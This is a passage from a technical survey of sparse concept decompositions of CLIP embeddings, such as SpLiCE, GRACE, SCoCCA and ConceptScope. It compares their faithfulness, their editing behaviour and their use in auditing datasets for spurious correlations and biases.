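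The test also favours methods fitted to its classes. SCoCCA matches each of its directions to a class by comparing it with the average embedding of labelled images from that class. This gives it one direction per class, and the test measures the effect of removing that direction. SpLiCE uses a general vocabulary with the class names added, and gets its vectors from text alone. This difference explains part of the gap, but SpLiCE's result is still weak. Trying to control a prediction by changing one word in a SpLiCE list will probably fail often.

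SpLiCE's edits preserved the rest of the image about as well as other methods' edits did. After an insertion, Gordon and colleagues removed the average directions of the old and new classes and compared what was left of the embeddings. With ViT-L/14, the cosine similarity was 0.70 for SpLiCE, 0.76 for SCoCCA and between 0.63 and 0.74 for the other methods.

### When removing a word does too much

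Peirone and colleagues report what looks like the opposite problem, concluding that SpLiCE puts too much weight on its first few words. They took pairs of similar videos, removed one concept from a word list, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the videos again. The similarity barely changed with their own method, GRACE, but fell sharply with SpLiCE, even though the videos still had the same location, main subject and objects.

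The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Gordon and colleagues classify rebuilt embeddings, in which "hound" can stand in for "beagle" because their vectors are similar. A comparison of word lists treats the two words as unrelated entries, so substituting one for the other counts as a mismatch.

The size of the change follows from the weights. Suppose two videos have identical word lists with weights that add up to 1, and we remove a word with weight p from one list. After we rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, the absolute differences between the lists total 2p, out of a maximum of 2. Removing a word with 60% of the weight gives a difference of 1.2, while removing one with 10% gives 0.2. The experiment confirms that SpLiCE's weights are concentrated, but any short description has to be concentrated to some degree. Peirone and colleagues illustrate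 the effect with selected pairs and give no average.

Their disentanglement test covers many more videos. It examines how the classifiers use the word weights to recognize which of 25 activities, such as cooking or sports, is the main one in a video. A word gets a disentanglement score of 100% if it helps to predict only one activity, and 0% if it is equally important for all of them. An activity gets a completeness score of 100% if a single word is enough to predict it.

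| Measure | SpLiCE | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disentanglement | 8.9% | 53.4% |
| Completeness | 18.3% | 93.8% |
| Mean average precision | 86.1% | 72.5% |

SpLiCE's weights predicted the activity better, but each of its words typically helped to predict several activities. The score measures how neatly words separate activities, although a word can be accurate without doing that. "Hand" and "table", for example, accurately describe both cooking and carpentry.

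GRACE also had an advantage because it was trained on videos from the same collection as the test videos. The table shows the version trained without the activity labels. Another version used the labels to make the word lists of similar videos more alike, but this raised disentanglement only to 53.9%. Familiarity with this kind of video may contribute to the difference, but the labels explain almost none of it.

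### What weights show without an edit

Kamiya and colleagues decomposed text prompts before and after training and compared the word weights, without any intervention. The training method, CoOp (Context Optimization), improved accuracy on all 11 datasets they tested, with the largest gain, 60.3 percentage points, on EuroSAT's satellite images.

On average, only 1.6 of a prompt's ten strongest words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Accuracy also tended to improve more on datasets where the weights changed more, with a correlation of 0.64.

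Kamiya and colleagues note that correlated words can replace one another in the fit, so some of the change in the words chosen for farmland may come from the decomposition and not from CoOp's learned prompt. They don't claim that CoOp taught CLIP a strange new idea of farmland. The vocabulary may also lack good words for satellite images. The correlation with accuracy is based on 11 datasets and may depend heavily on EuroSAT, which had both the largest change and the largest gain.

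Even if "baseman" accurately describes how the embedding changed, that change may not affect classification. Suppose training adds the same vector s to every class's text embedding. An image's score then changes by z · s for every class, so the ranking stays the same, apart from the effect of rescaling. The words that describe s could have large weights in every prompt and no influence on the choice between classes. The weight of "baseman" rises for both farmland and "lined", a texture class in another dataset, so the word probably reflects something about trained prompts in general.

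Removing "baseman" and "defend" from the reconstructions of all the EuroSAT prompts and measuring accuracy again would show whether the rebuilt classifier depends on those words. Training CoOp several times from different random starts would show how much of the turnover in the word lists happens by chance.

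## Auditing datasets and finding spurious correlations

A word's weight can be unreliable for a single image but still informative when averaged over hundreds. If "shampoo" appears by mistake in a few photographs of cats and about as many of dogs, the mistakes cancel in a comparison of the two groups. A word with a much larger average weight in one group is worth investigating because it may point to a spurious correlation, such as a background that tends to appear with a label but isn't part of the label's meaning.

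### From single images to a whole class

An audit with SpLiCE takes five steps:

1. Decompose every image with the same vocabulary, the same averages for centering and the same λ.
2. Group the images by class, by training and test split, or by year. Average each word's weight within each group, counting an image without the word as zero.
3. Subtract one group's averages from the other's.
4. List the words with the largest differences in either direction.
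5. Look at the images behind those words, and at a random sample of the other images, and count how many show what the word names.

For word j and groups A and B, step 3 computes

dⱼ = (average of wⱼ over A) − (average of wⱼ over B).

Bhalla and colleagues point out that a conventional audit needs labels for both the groups and the suspicious feature. To check whether a class has too many beach photographs, for example, someone usually has to think of beaches first and then label every image for them. SpLiCE needs only the group labels, which most datasets already have, because its vocabulary supplies 15,000 candidate features.

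It is still necessary to look at the images, because a weight describes an embedding, and the embedding can misrepresent the image. The random sample in step 5 matters because SpLiCE often gives no weight to the exact name of something in the picture, so the share of images that give a word weight can be far below the share that show what it names.

A concept histogram is a bar chart of the most common words for one class. In ImageNet's "bakery" class, the second most common word was "cupcake", and Bhalla and colleagues found that 7 of the 50 test photographs were close-ups of cupcakes. The words for the "balloon" class included "parachute" and "flying", because the class contains hot-air balloons rather than party balloons. The two elephant classes had words for places, including "jungle", "africa" and "kerala" (a state in India).

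A few similar images can be enough to put a word in a class's histogram, because the rest of the class is often so varied. For example, "kitten" and "chihuahua" were among the top seven words for "feather boa", and inspection turned up three photographs of cats and two of chihuahuas wearing boas. A histogram therefore shows what recurs in a class, which may be far from typical of it.

### Women in swimwear, camels in deserts

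In CIFAR-100, which has 600 images per class, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then went through the images in the "woman" class and found that at least 70 of the 600 (about 12%) show women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

The words led to the discovery, and counting the images by hand confirmed it. The count also measures how common the pattern is, which a word's presence in the top ten does not. A model trained on these images could learn to treat bare skin or a bikini as evidence that a person is a woman.

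The comparison with men is less secure. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the combined weight of "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" and found these concepts much more often in images of women. The pattern appears in both the training and the test images, so it is unlikely to be chance. But men at the beach are often bare-chested, which none of the four words describes. CLIP may also associate "swimwear" more with women than with men who wear equally little. Counting partly undressed men and women by the same rule would show how much the two classes differ.

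A second CIFAR-100 comparison used the word "desert", which had more weight for camels than for kangaroos. A classifier could use sand to tell the two apart, and might then mistake a kangaroo in a desert for a camel. Bhalla and colleagues also found a correlation between monarch butterflies and purple flowers.

These two correlations differ from the one for women because camels do live in deserts and butterflies do visit flowers. Even if the dataset represents the world accurately, a classifier trained on it may learn a shortcut. An audit can reveal the correlation, but whether it is a fault depends on how the classifier will be used. Relying on sand to recognize camels hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but a system that has to recognize camels in zoos should not do so.

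### Two datasets with known answers

Waterbirds is a good test of the procedure because its creators controlled the backgrounds by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training split, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water. In the validation and test splits, half of each kind are on land.

"Bamboo" was the word with the most weight for landbirds in training. This is an accurate description, since bamboo forest is one of the dataset's backgrounds. If a land background adds about 0.020 to the average weight of "bamboo" whichever bird is in front of it, and a water background adds nothing, the known proportions predict all the averages:

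| Class and split | Share on land | Predicted weight | Measured weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds, training | 95% | 0.019 | 0.0196 |
| Waterbirds, training | 5% | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Landbirds, validation and test | 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds, validation and test | 50% | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The prediction is close, so the average weight here is nearly proportional to how common the background is. This is some of the best evidence for SpLiCE as an auditing tool. However, the measured weights for waterbirds imply only about 0.015 per land background, a quarter less than for landbirds. The same kind of scenery seems to get a different weight depending on what is in front of it, so two groups could differ modestly in average weight even if their backgrounds were equally common.

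Bhalla and colleagues also compared whole splits by averaging the weights of each class and measuring the distance between the lists:

| Class | Training and validation | Training and test | Validation and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 0.0182 | 0.0182 | 0.005 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0229 | 0.0188 | 0.009 |

The distances correctly show that the training split is the one that differs from the others. If they are Euclidean distances, "bamboo" alone accounts for 28% of the squared distance between the training and validation landbirds.

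The validation and test splits have the same mix of backgrounds, but the distance between them isn't zero, which sampling noise can explain. The validation split has 933 landbirds and 266 waterbirds, and the test split has 4,510 and 1,284. If images of both kinds vary about equally, noise alone should make the waterbird distance 1.9 times the landbird distance, and the published ratio is 1.8. A distance between two splits therefore needs a baseline, such as the typical distance between two random samples of the same sizes from one split.

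Bhalla and colleagues used Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of car models from 1991 to 2012, to test whether the weights can follow a change over time. For each model year, they calculated the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" as shares of the total weight of all words, and plotted them next to the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars. The curves mostly rose and fell together, including during a jump in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

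They warn that the weights have no meaningful unit, so the curves show which years had more yellow cars but not what percentage was yellow. "Yellow" and "convertible" are also easy cases, since both have common names and are easy to see. The trend describes the dataset rather than cars on the road, because Stanford Cars covers only selected models. One popular yellow sports car can dominate a year with few other models.

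### "Doll" in a class without dolls

Waterbirds and Stanford Cars have known answers to check the results against, but most datasets don't. A word in a histogram can reflect the images, CLIP, or the fitting procedure.

"Doll" is a common word for ImageNet's "kimono" class, although the pictures show only real people, so an auditor who trusted the word list would wrongly report that the class contains dolls. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the word to CLIP, or to the captions of people in kimonos in its training data. This is plausible, because many pictures of kimonos on the web must show traditional Japanese dolls.

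The fit also has some influence on the word rankings. In the first version of the paper, with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words, "doll" and "dolls" ranked third and fourth. In the final version, with a larger vocabulary and a rule against near-duplicates, "doll" ranked seventh for the same class. The change probably comes from the vocabulary and the settings. "Doll" stayed in the top seven, which suggests that the fit affects its rank more than whether it appears.

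Several checks can help to separate the explanations:

| Check | If the cause is the dataset | If the cause is CLIP | If the cause is the fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look at the images with the word | They show dolls | They show no dolls | They show no dolls |
| Compare similarity to "doll" with that of other pictures of people | It is higher | It is higher | It is about the same |
| Change λ or remove overlapping words | "Doll" stays | "Doll" stays | "Doll" may disappear |
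| Use a CLIP model trained on other data | "Doll" stays | "Doll" may disappear | The result could be either |

These results are only indications, because there can be more than one cause. In the last check, if "doll" disappeared with another CLIP model, that would count against the dataset as the cause. If it stayed, the result would prove little, because CLIP models trained on different web collections can share the same stereotypes.

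Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, ran a more decisive experiment by editing the images. They cut 100 albatrosses out of Waterbirds photographs and pasted them onto ocean or forest backgrounds. The images' average similarity to the word "albatross" was 0.281 with ocean backgrounds and 0.252 with forest backgrounds. The birds were the same, so CLIP itself must associate albatrosses with the sea.

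CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities. If a competing label's score stayed the same, the difference of 0.029 from changing the background would therefore alter the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. A similar experiment for the kimono class would show the same people in other clothes. If "doll" then disappeared, the garment would be responsible rather than the people's faces or poses.

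### Learned features in place of words

Choi and Lim audit datasets without a fixed vocabulary. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds each input from a few of them. They trained it on CLIP's internal representations of patches of ImageNet images. They kept the 3,103 of its 32,768 features that were strong enough to be clear and not active in too many images. GPT-4o then named each of these features from the five images in which it was strongest, for about $7 in total.

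The larger difference from SpLiCE is that ConceptScope sorts the features automatically. For each class, it separates target concepts, which are needed to recognize the class, from context concepts, which merely accompany it. For the class "sea turtle", the turtle's shell is a target concept and a beach is a context concept.

To decide which is which, the method covers up the part of the image where a feature is active, and then covers up everything else. Let s be CLIP's similarity between the whole image and the class name, s₋ the similarity without the feature's region, and s₊ the similarity with only that region. The feature's score is the average over images of

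½(s/s₋ + s₊/s).

In the "freight car" example, hiding the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only the train raised it to 0.27. The score is ½(1.25 + 1.08), or about 1.17. Hiding the railroad tracks made almost no difference, and showing only the tracks lowered the similarity, so tracks count as context. Across datasets, target concepts scored 1.01 on average and context concepts scored 0.87.

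A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts. With this rule, Choi and Lim found necklaces on mannequins, an East Asian cultural context for "bridegroom", and New York City for "ice skating rink". They also report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Leatherbacks spend nearly all their lives at sea, so these images misrepresent the animal's habitat, whereas images of camels in deserts would not.

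They criticize earlier audits, including SpLiCE's comparison of women and men, because they are limited to predefined gender categories and require someone to specify what counts as a bias. The first objection is too strong, since SpLiCE also audited camels, birds and cars. The second is fair, because SpLiCE does not distinguish "hump" from "desert" in a list for camels, and a person has to decide which word is part of the label's meaning.

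The automatic rule compares a concept with the other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. A blurred background could therefore count as a bias in every class without helping a classifier distinguish any of them, although removing the most widely active features at the start reduces this risk. The threshold is also relative, so if activations followed a normal distribution, about one context concept in six would exceed it however balanced the dataset was. The reported average of 2.45 bias concepts per class therefore doesn't measure how biased the datasets are.

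The sorting also depends on CLIP, which could mistake the ocean for part of an albatross. It didn't in the experiment with pasted birds, where "ocean" scored 0.83 and 0.88 on the two backgrounds and "seabird" scored 1.05 and 1.15. Choi and Lim also repeated the sorting with three CLIP models trained on different data. The average agreement was 0.875 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the sorting is stable, but all three models learned from web captions and may share some errors.

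To test the method against known answers, they looked for planted biases. In each class, they took the ten test images in which another class's bias concept was strongest and checked how many contained the planted feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of the images did, and two of the three competing methods also scored 100%. On NICO++, which contains photos of objects in varied contexts, the share was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best competitor. The competing methods train a classifier and examine its mistakes, so these methods can miss a bias when the test set has no counterexamples. The comparison doesn't include SpLiCE.

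Learned features aren't limited to things with common names, but someone still has to name them, and a name based on five images can be too broad or too narrow. The features also depend on what CLIP represents well. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for how accurately it detects attributes, ConceptScope scored 0.83 for objects, 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions.

### Volcanoes in Chile

Peirone and colleagues used GRACE, which keeps a fixed vocabulary of words, to list the five strongest words for several ImageNet classes. For "volcano", the class name comes first, followed by "chile", "view towards" and "indonesia". For "rickshaw", "tokyo" comes first, followed by "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery".

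Peirone and colleagues interpret the place names as a correlation between objects and locations. The dataset may contain this correlation. For example, ImageNet also labels the rickshaw class "jinrikisha", the Japanese name, and a web search for that name would favour pictures from Japan. But "chile" could come from CLIP's training instead. Captions often give a volcano's location, so CLIP may have learned to associate any snow-capped cone with countries known for volcanoes. Decomposing photographs of volcanoes in Iceland or Hawaii could test this. If "chile" still had a large weight, its weight in the ImageNet results would not be evidence of where ImageNet's volcanoes are.

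On ImageNet, one of GRACE's training objectives uses the class labels to make word lists more alike within a class and less alike between classes. This could exaggerate any differences between classes, including a weak association with a country. SpLiCE's class averages can't have this problem because SpLiCE decomposes each image without using its class label. Peirone and colleagues don't claim that the words cause CLIP's predictions.

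Locating a word in the image can help explain it. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on a different model, TIPSv2, whose embeddings of small image patches can be compared with text. On ADE20K, a set of scenes with every object outlined, GRACE located concepts better than ConceptScope, scoring 0.482 to 0.399, where 1 is perfect. Part of the improvement may be due to the different model. A map like this could show whether "doll" comes from a face or a garment. It would be less useful for "chile", because a country isn't an object in the picture.

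### Thousands of words at once

A vocabulary of 15,000 words and a set of 100 classes give 1.5 million word-class pairs. If no word were really connected to any class, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about 75,000 pairs. An auditor who read only the top of the list would see the pairs with the strongest associations by chance.

Sparsity makes this worse because, with 15 words per image, the average entry appears in one image out of a thousand, or less than one image per CIFAR-100 class. Many differences between classes therefore come from one or two images. Reporting how many images contain each word, alongside its average weight, exposes these cases. It also distinguishes a word with a small weight in every image from one with a large weight in a few, which can have the same average.

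A permutation test can set a reasonable threshold. The auditor shuffles the class labels a thousand times, repeating the comparison and recording the largest difference each time. A difference in the original data that exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can also find words in one half of the data and test them in the other. However, neither method would have ruled out "doll", because an association CLIP makes consistently is not due to chance and would appear in both halves.

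Averaging the weights can also hide a widespread feature. Suppose λ is 0.2 and each word's weight is its similarity minus λ. One word has a similarity of 0.15 to every image in a class. Another has a similarity of 0.60 to a tenth of the images and zero to the rest:

| Word | Average similarity | Average weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly present in every image | 0.15 | 0 |
| Strongly present in one image out of ten | 0.06 | 0.04 |

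Because the decomposition sets small weights to zero, an audit of the weights could miss a faint feature even if it is common, such as a faint watermark on every photograph, and would report only a rarer, stronger one. Also comparing the classes' average similarities to each word would help, because similarities have no threshold.

Auditing small images requires extra caution. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP enlarges them to 224 pixels before dividing them into 49 patches, so each patch covers fewer than five original pixels per side. At that resolution, CLIP may infer a bikini from an area of skin colour, and a person checking the image may also have to guess. Two people judging the images separately, without seeing the words, would give a more reliable count.

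An audit also can't reveal a bias that its vocabulary has no words for. If every picture from one hospital has the same scratch on the lens, SpLiCE may describe the scratch with a vague substitute such as "vintage" or miss it entirely, so an audit that finds no bias is weak evidence that the dataset has none.

### From a biased dataset to a biased model

A classifier won't necessarily use a correlation in its training data as a shortcut. Choi and Lim looked for evidence of such shortcuts in 34 models trained on ImageNet. They divided the test images of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, followed by only the target, then only the bias, and was lowest when both were weak. The drop between the first two groups is consistent with models relying on context, although images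 with unusual backgrounds may also be harder in other ways.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) studies the classifier more directly by decomposing its activations, rather than CLIP embeddings, into nonnegative concepts. The method needs no bias labels. The experiments test the audit on images with the same spurious correlation as the training data, images with none, and images with a different one. This design is useful because an audit that works only on images with the original bias might be detecting bias in the images rather than in the classifier.

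### Skin lesions and places on a map

Medical images often contain biases that web captions rarely describe. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, some pictures include coloured calibration patches, mostly next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to associate the patches with benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) trained a model to generate its own concepts for such images. The model produced "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture", although it was given no information about the patches. SpLiCE's vocabulary has no phrases longer than two words, but a sum of "orange" and "sticker" might also have revealed the patches.

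The study then used these concepts to filter a set of 29,967 images. The filter flagged 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged contained a patch. To measure the effect, the experimenters inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognized correctly. The classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong, and it still got 59.9% wrong after retraining on the filtered data.

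Inserting the patches changed nothing else in the picture, so the result is strong evidence that the patches affect the classifier's decisions. The remaining errors show that finding a bias is much easier than removing it. The experimenters also used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter, so the procedure wasn't entirely label-free.

Lazard and colleagues used SpLiCE in a pathology study, but to explain classifiers rather than to compare parts of a dataset. An audit of medical scans could follow their example by taking both the vocabulary and the average image embedding from the same field as the scans.

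*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to location encoders, networks that represent a place on Earth as an embedding. The dictionary still consists of centered text embeddings, but the reconstruction adds back the average location embedding instead of the average image embedding. The same audit could compare cities with farmland, or one continent with another. A location embedding has no corresponding photograph to inspect, so checking a word like "desert" would require a map or satellite image of the place.

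## Methods that learn the dictionary or the mapping

SpLiCE takes its dictionary from text alone and solves a separate optimization problem for each image. Most later methods first train on a large set of images, which lets them adapt the dictionary, the weights or both. They usually preserve CLIP's behaviour better, but the meaning of each word in a decomposition then depends partly on the training.

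The zero-shot concept bottleneck models of Yamaguchi and colleagues change the least, because they need no training. They fit each image with only the 2,048 phrases most similar to it:

minimize ‖C_S w − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where the columns of C_S are the embeddings of those phrases and w can have negative entries. Similarity only decides which phrases compete, and the Lasso decides how much each one counts. In tests with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Ozdemir and colleagues found that this method scored 46.2% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 53.0%. On the CUB birds it scored only 18.9%, compared with 47.4%.

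### Aligning images and text before the fit

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, can match the directions along which images vary with the different directions along which texts vary. In the earlier example, image embeddings varied only from left to right and text embeddings only up and down. If images further to the right always have captions further up, CCA pairs the two directions, because an image's horizontal position predicts its caption's vertical position.

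Gordon and colleagues use CCA to build the dictionary for SCoCCA (Sparse Concept CCA). Let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of the centered image and text embeddings, and Σ_XY the covariance between the two. SCoCCA whitens both groups, which makes their spread equal in every direction, and then computes a singular value decomposition:

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2) = Q_x S Q_yᵀ.

The columns of Q_x are directions in the whitened image space, ordered by how strongly they correlate with text. Undoing the whitening gives the dictionary, C = Σ_X^(1/2) Q_x.

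SCoCCA names these directions by pairing each one with the average image embedding of a different class, choosing the pairs that maximize total cosine similarity. It then fits each new image with a Lasso whose weights can be positive or negative.

Gordon and colleagues justify CCA by relating it to CLIP's training loss. One part of that loss pulls matching images and captions together, and another pushes mismatched ones apart. On whitened embeddings, CCA's objective equals the first part up to a constant factor. CCA has no counterpart to the second part, but its whitening constraint keeps the embeddings from all collapsing to one point.

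On 500 ImageNet classes, SCoCCA's reconstructions scored 74% with ViT-L/14 and 60% with ViT-B/32, compared with 75% and 63% for CLIP itself. The cosine similarity between reconstructions and original embeddings was 0.99 with ViT-L/14 and 1.00 with ViT-B/32.

The main reason for the high similarity is that the dictionary has nearly as many directions as the embedding has entries. For a centered embedding x and a full set of 512 directions, the weights w = Q_xᵀ Σ_X^(−1/2) x give

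Cw = Σ_X^(1/2) Q_x Q_xᵀ Σ_X^(−1/2) x = x.

This holds for any rotation Q_x, so the reconstruction would be perfect even if the captions were random. SCoCCA uses 500 directions, only 12 fewer than a full set for ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 entries, so 500 directions leave out a little more.

In the paper, the method of Zhao and colleagues, which rotates the principal components of the image embeddings, reached a cosine similarity of only 0.90 with ViT-L/14, and its squared error was almost four times SCoCCA's. This is puzzling because principal components give the lowest possible squared error for any fixed number of directions, at least on the data used to compute them. SCoCCA shouldn't have a much lower error with the same number of directions, so the set-ups probably differed.

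SCoCCA gives up a lot of sparsity in return. Its accuracy was highest when about half of the weights were zero, leaving around 250 concepts per image. With ViT-L/14, the ten strongest concepts accounted for 30% of the total squared weight, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. SCoCCA's top ten concepts are therefore a small part of what produced the 0.99.

A dictionary learned with CCA doesn't have an open vocabulary. CCA can't produce more directions than the embedding has entries, so a ViT-B/32 dictionary can have at most 512 concepts. Naming each concept also requires labelled images.

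The text may contribute little more than class labels. ImageNet has no captions, so its images are presumably paired with class prompts such as "An image of a beagle", which only identify the class. CCA finds the same image directions after any invertible linear transformation of the text embeddings. If the prompts' embeddings are linearly independent, 500 arbitrary codes, one per class, would therefore do about as well as the 500 prompts. CCA would then amount to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding directions that separate labelled classes. This would help explain why removing a class concept in SCoCCA so strongly affects a classifier for the same classes.

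Accurate reconstructions are useful for editing images. Gordon and colleagues decomposed the embedding of a scene, swapped the weights of "cube" and "cylinder", and used the image generator unCLIP to turn the result into a picture with the two shapes exchanged. SCoCCA is a better choice than SpLiCE for editing a few hundred known classes when labelled images of them are available, but it is much less suitable for discovering what an unfamiliar image contains.

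### Learning how to weight the words

GRACE keeps CLIP's word embeddings as its dictionary but replaces the optimization with a trained network. Peirone and colleagues compute the weights and the reconstruction in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity αⱼ between the image and each word.
2. Multiply it by a gate hⱼ(z) between 0 and 1, which a small neural network computes from the image embedding z.
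3. Turn the gated similarities into weights with w = softmax(α̃/τ), where α̃ⱼ = αⱼhⱼ(z) and τ = 0.05.
4. Reconstruct the image embedding as ẑ = QCw, where Q is a learned rotation.

The earlier picture of a cat and a sink shows why the gate is necessary:

| Word | Similarity | Weight without a gate | A suitable gate | Weight with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
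| kitten | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| sink | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Without a gate, "kitten" gets a third of the weight and "sink" gets almost none. With these gates, the weights have almost the right proportions (0.8 to 0.6). SpLiCE's fit suppresses "kitten" automatically, but GRACE's network has to learn from other images when to suppress it.

There is some evidence that it does. The vocabulary has 120 clusters of related words, and Peirone and colleagues counted how many of these clusters the 25 strongest words for an ImageNet class came from. The median was 16 with the gate and 9 without it.

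The training loss doesn't directly measure the distance between a reconstruction and its original. One term rewards each reconstruction for being more similar to its own original than to the other images in the batch. The other compares the similarity of every pair of images before and after reconstruction:

‖ẐẐᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²,

where the rows of Z and Ẑ are the original and reconstructed embeddings. If two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, their reconstructions should too. Rotating all the reconstructions together would not change this second term, so the first is what keeps them near the original images.

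To encourage sparsity, Peirone and colleagues use a penalty that falls as more weights approach zero. The Lasso penalty wouldn't work because softmax weights always add up to 1, so it would be the same for every decomposition. Their loss also includes the term mentioned earlier, which uses the images' category labels.

Softmax never produces an exact zero, and with a large vocabulary the small weights can add up. In CLIP, the similarity between an image and a fitting word is about 0.3. If the gate is fully open for that word and fully closed for another, the first gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of the second. With the 18,490-word vocabulary used for images, if the gate were fully open for 50 such words and fully closed for the other 18,440, the 50 would hold only about half of the total weight. A short list of GRACE's top words may therefore leave out much of what goes into the reconstruction.

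The rotation lets the reconstruction cross the modality gap. Peirone and colleagues tested it on videos by replacing it with nothing at all or with an unrestricted matrix:

| Mapping | Accuracy at picking the right clip out of five | Correlation with human ratings of video similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.9% | 0.539 |
| Rotation | 81.4% | 0.510 |
| Unrestricted matrix | 81.3% | 0.483 |

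An unrestricted matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes how similar the words are to each other. A rotation preserves these similarities and is just as accurate here. But even with the rotation, the weights agreed less with human ratings than they did with no mapping, so fitting the images better lost some of the words' meaning.

With the larger vocabulary, GRACE's weights had a correlation of 0.563 with the ratings, compared with 0.517 for the original embeddings. This doesn't establish Peirone and colleagues' conclusion that the concept bottleneck filters out irrelevant noise, because the two scores come from different procedures. They compared the two videos' weights directly, but compared each original embedding with the other video's caption. When they used the caption procedure for GRACE's reconstructions, the correlation fell to 0.415, below SpLiCE's 0.447,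 so GRACE's advantage on this task is limited to its weights.

GRACE needs a fair amount of training, although CLIP stays frozen. The image version makes 25 passes over ImageNet, or about 62,500 steps with batches of 512. The video version makes five passes over 3.8 million clips, or about 148,000 steps with batches of 128. Peirone and colleagues trained on RTX 4090 graphics cards but don't report the total time. For images, they computed the CLIP embeddings in advance, so each step runs only the gate, the weighted sum and the rotation.

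### Taking the words from captions

*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan et al., 2025) introduces EXPLAIN-R, which gets its words from a different model. For ImageNet, the captioning model BLIP-2 generates ten captions per image, and the share of captions that contain a word serves as evidence for that word. The vocabulary excludes words that are very rare or very common in the captions.

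EXPLAIN-R then learns a surrogate embedding ẑ, a linear combination of the concepts evident in the image. Training makes the surrogate behave like CLIP when compared with texts:

cos(ẑᵢ, tⱼ) ≈ cos(zᵢ, tⱼ)

for each image i and text j in a batch. The surrogate can therefore differ from the original embedding wherever the difference doesn't affect these similarities. In a user study, participants found its explanations more relevant, complete and useful than those of a baseline.

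A caption is much better evidence of what an image shows than of what CLIP's embedding contains. If a BLIP-2 caption mentions a toaster that is missing from CLIP's embedding, EXPLAIN-R can still use "toaster" as a concept. The retrieval results suggest that captions do add outside information. With training data for the target dataset, EXPLAIN-R ranked the correct Flickr30k caption first for 74.5% of images, compared with 67.2% for CLIP. A surrogate that outperforms the original by this much can't be a close copy of it, and EXPLAIN-R's faithfulness on this task was 66.4%.

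To see how much the captions matter, Peirone and colleagues replaced them with the words most similar to the image according to CLIP. They trained each version on ImageNet and applied it to the other datasets without further training. In this table, the first number is accuracy and the second is faithfulness, both in percent. For COCO, accuracy means that the correct caption came first:

| Images | CLIP | EXPLAIN-R with captions | EXPLAIN-R with CLIP similarities | GRACE |
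| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 61.9 | 50.8 / 50.2 | 52.5 / 67.7 | 48.0 / 60.2 |
| Flowers102 | 63.4 | 15.5 / 16.6 | 26.7 / 35.0 | 32.1 / 41.8 |
| Food101 | 80.9 | 45.9 / 45.8 | 55.7 / 61.0 | 62.7 / 66.8 |
| COCO | 51.9 | 44.2 / 46.7 | 35.2 / 51.3 | 41.8 / 54.8 |

Switching from captions to CLIP's own similarities raised faithfulness on all four datasets but lowered accuracy on COCO by nine points. Someone who compared the two versions only by COCO accuracy would therefore choose the caption-based one, which explains CLIP less well.

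The modified EXPLAIN-R also beats GRACE on ImageNet by both measures, but GRACE loses less performance on new datasets. Peirone and colleagues tested this further by training GRACE on some ImageNet classes and applying it to others that shared as few concepts with them as possible. It did nearly as well as a version trained on every class. However, GRACE kept only half of CLIP's accuracy on flowers, so training on ImageNet doesn't work equally well for every subject.

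Captions are also expensive. For the 3.8 million video clips, writing captions for eight frames per clip took about 3,000 GPU hours.

### Preserving CLIP's scores instead of its embeddings

Someone who only wants to explain a zero-shot label doesn't need to rebuild the image embedding. EZPC (Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts), the method of Ozdemir and colleagues, multiplies both the image embedding v and the label embedding t by a learned matrix A with one column per concept. The score of the label is the dot product of the two results:

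(vA) · (tA) = Σⱼ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ),

where aⱼ is column j. Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. For example, "red feathers" contributes a lot if both the image and the label "cardinal" are similar to its column.

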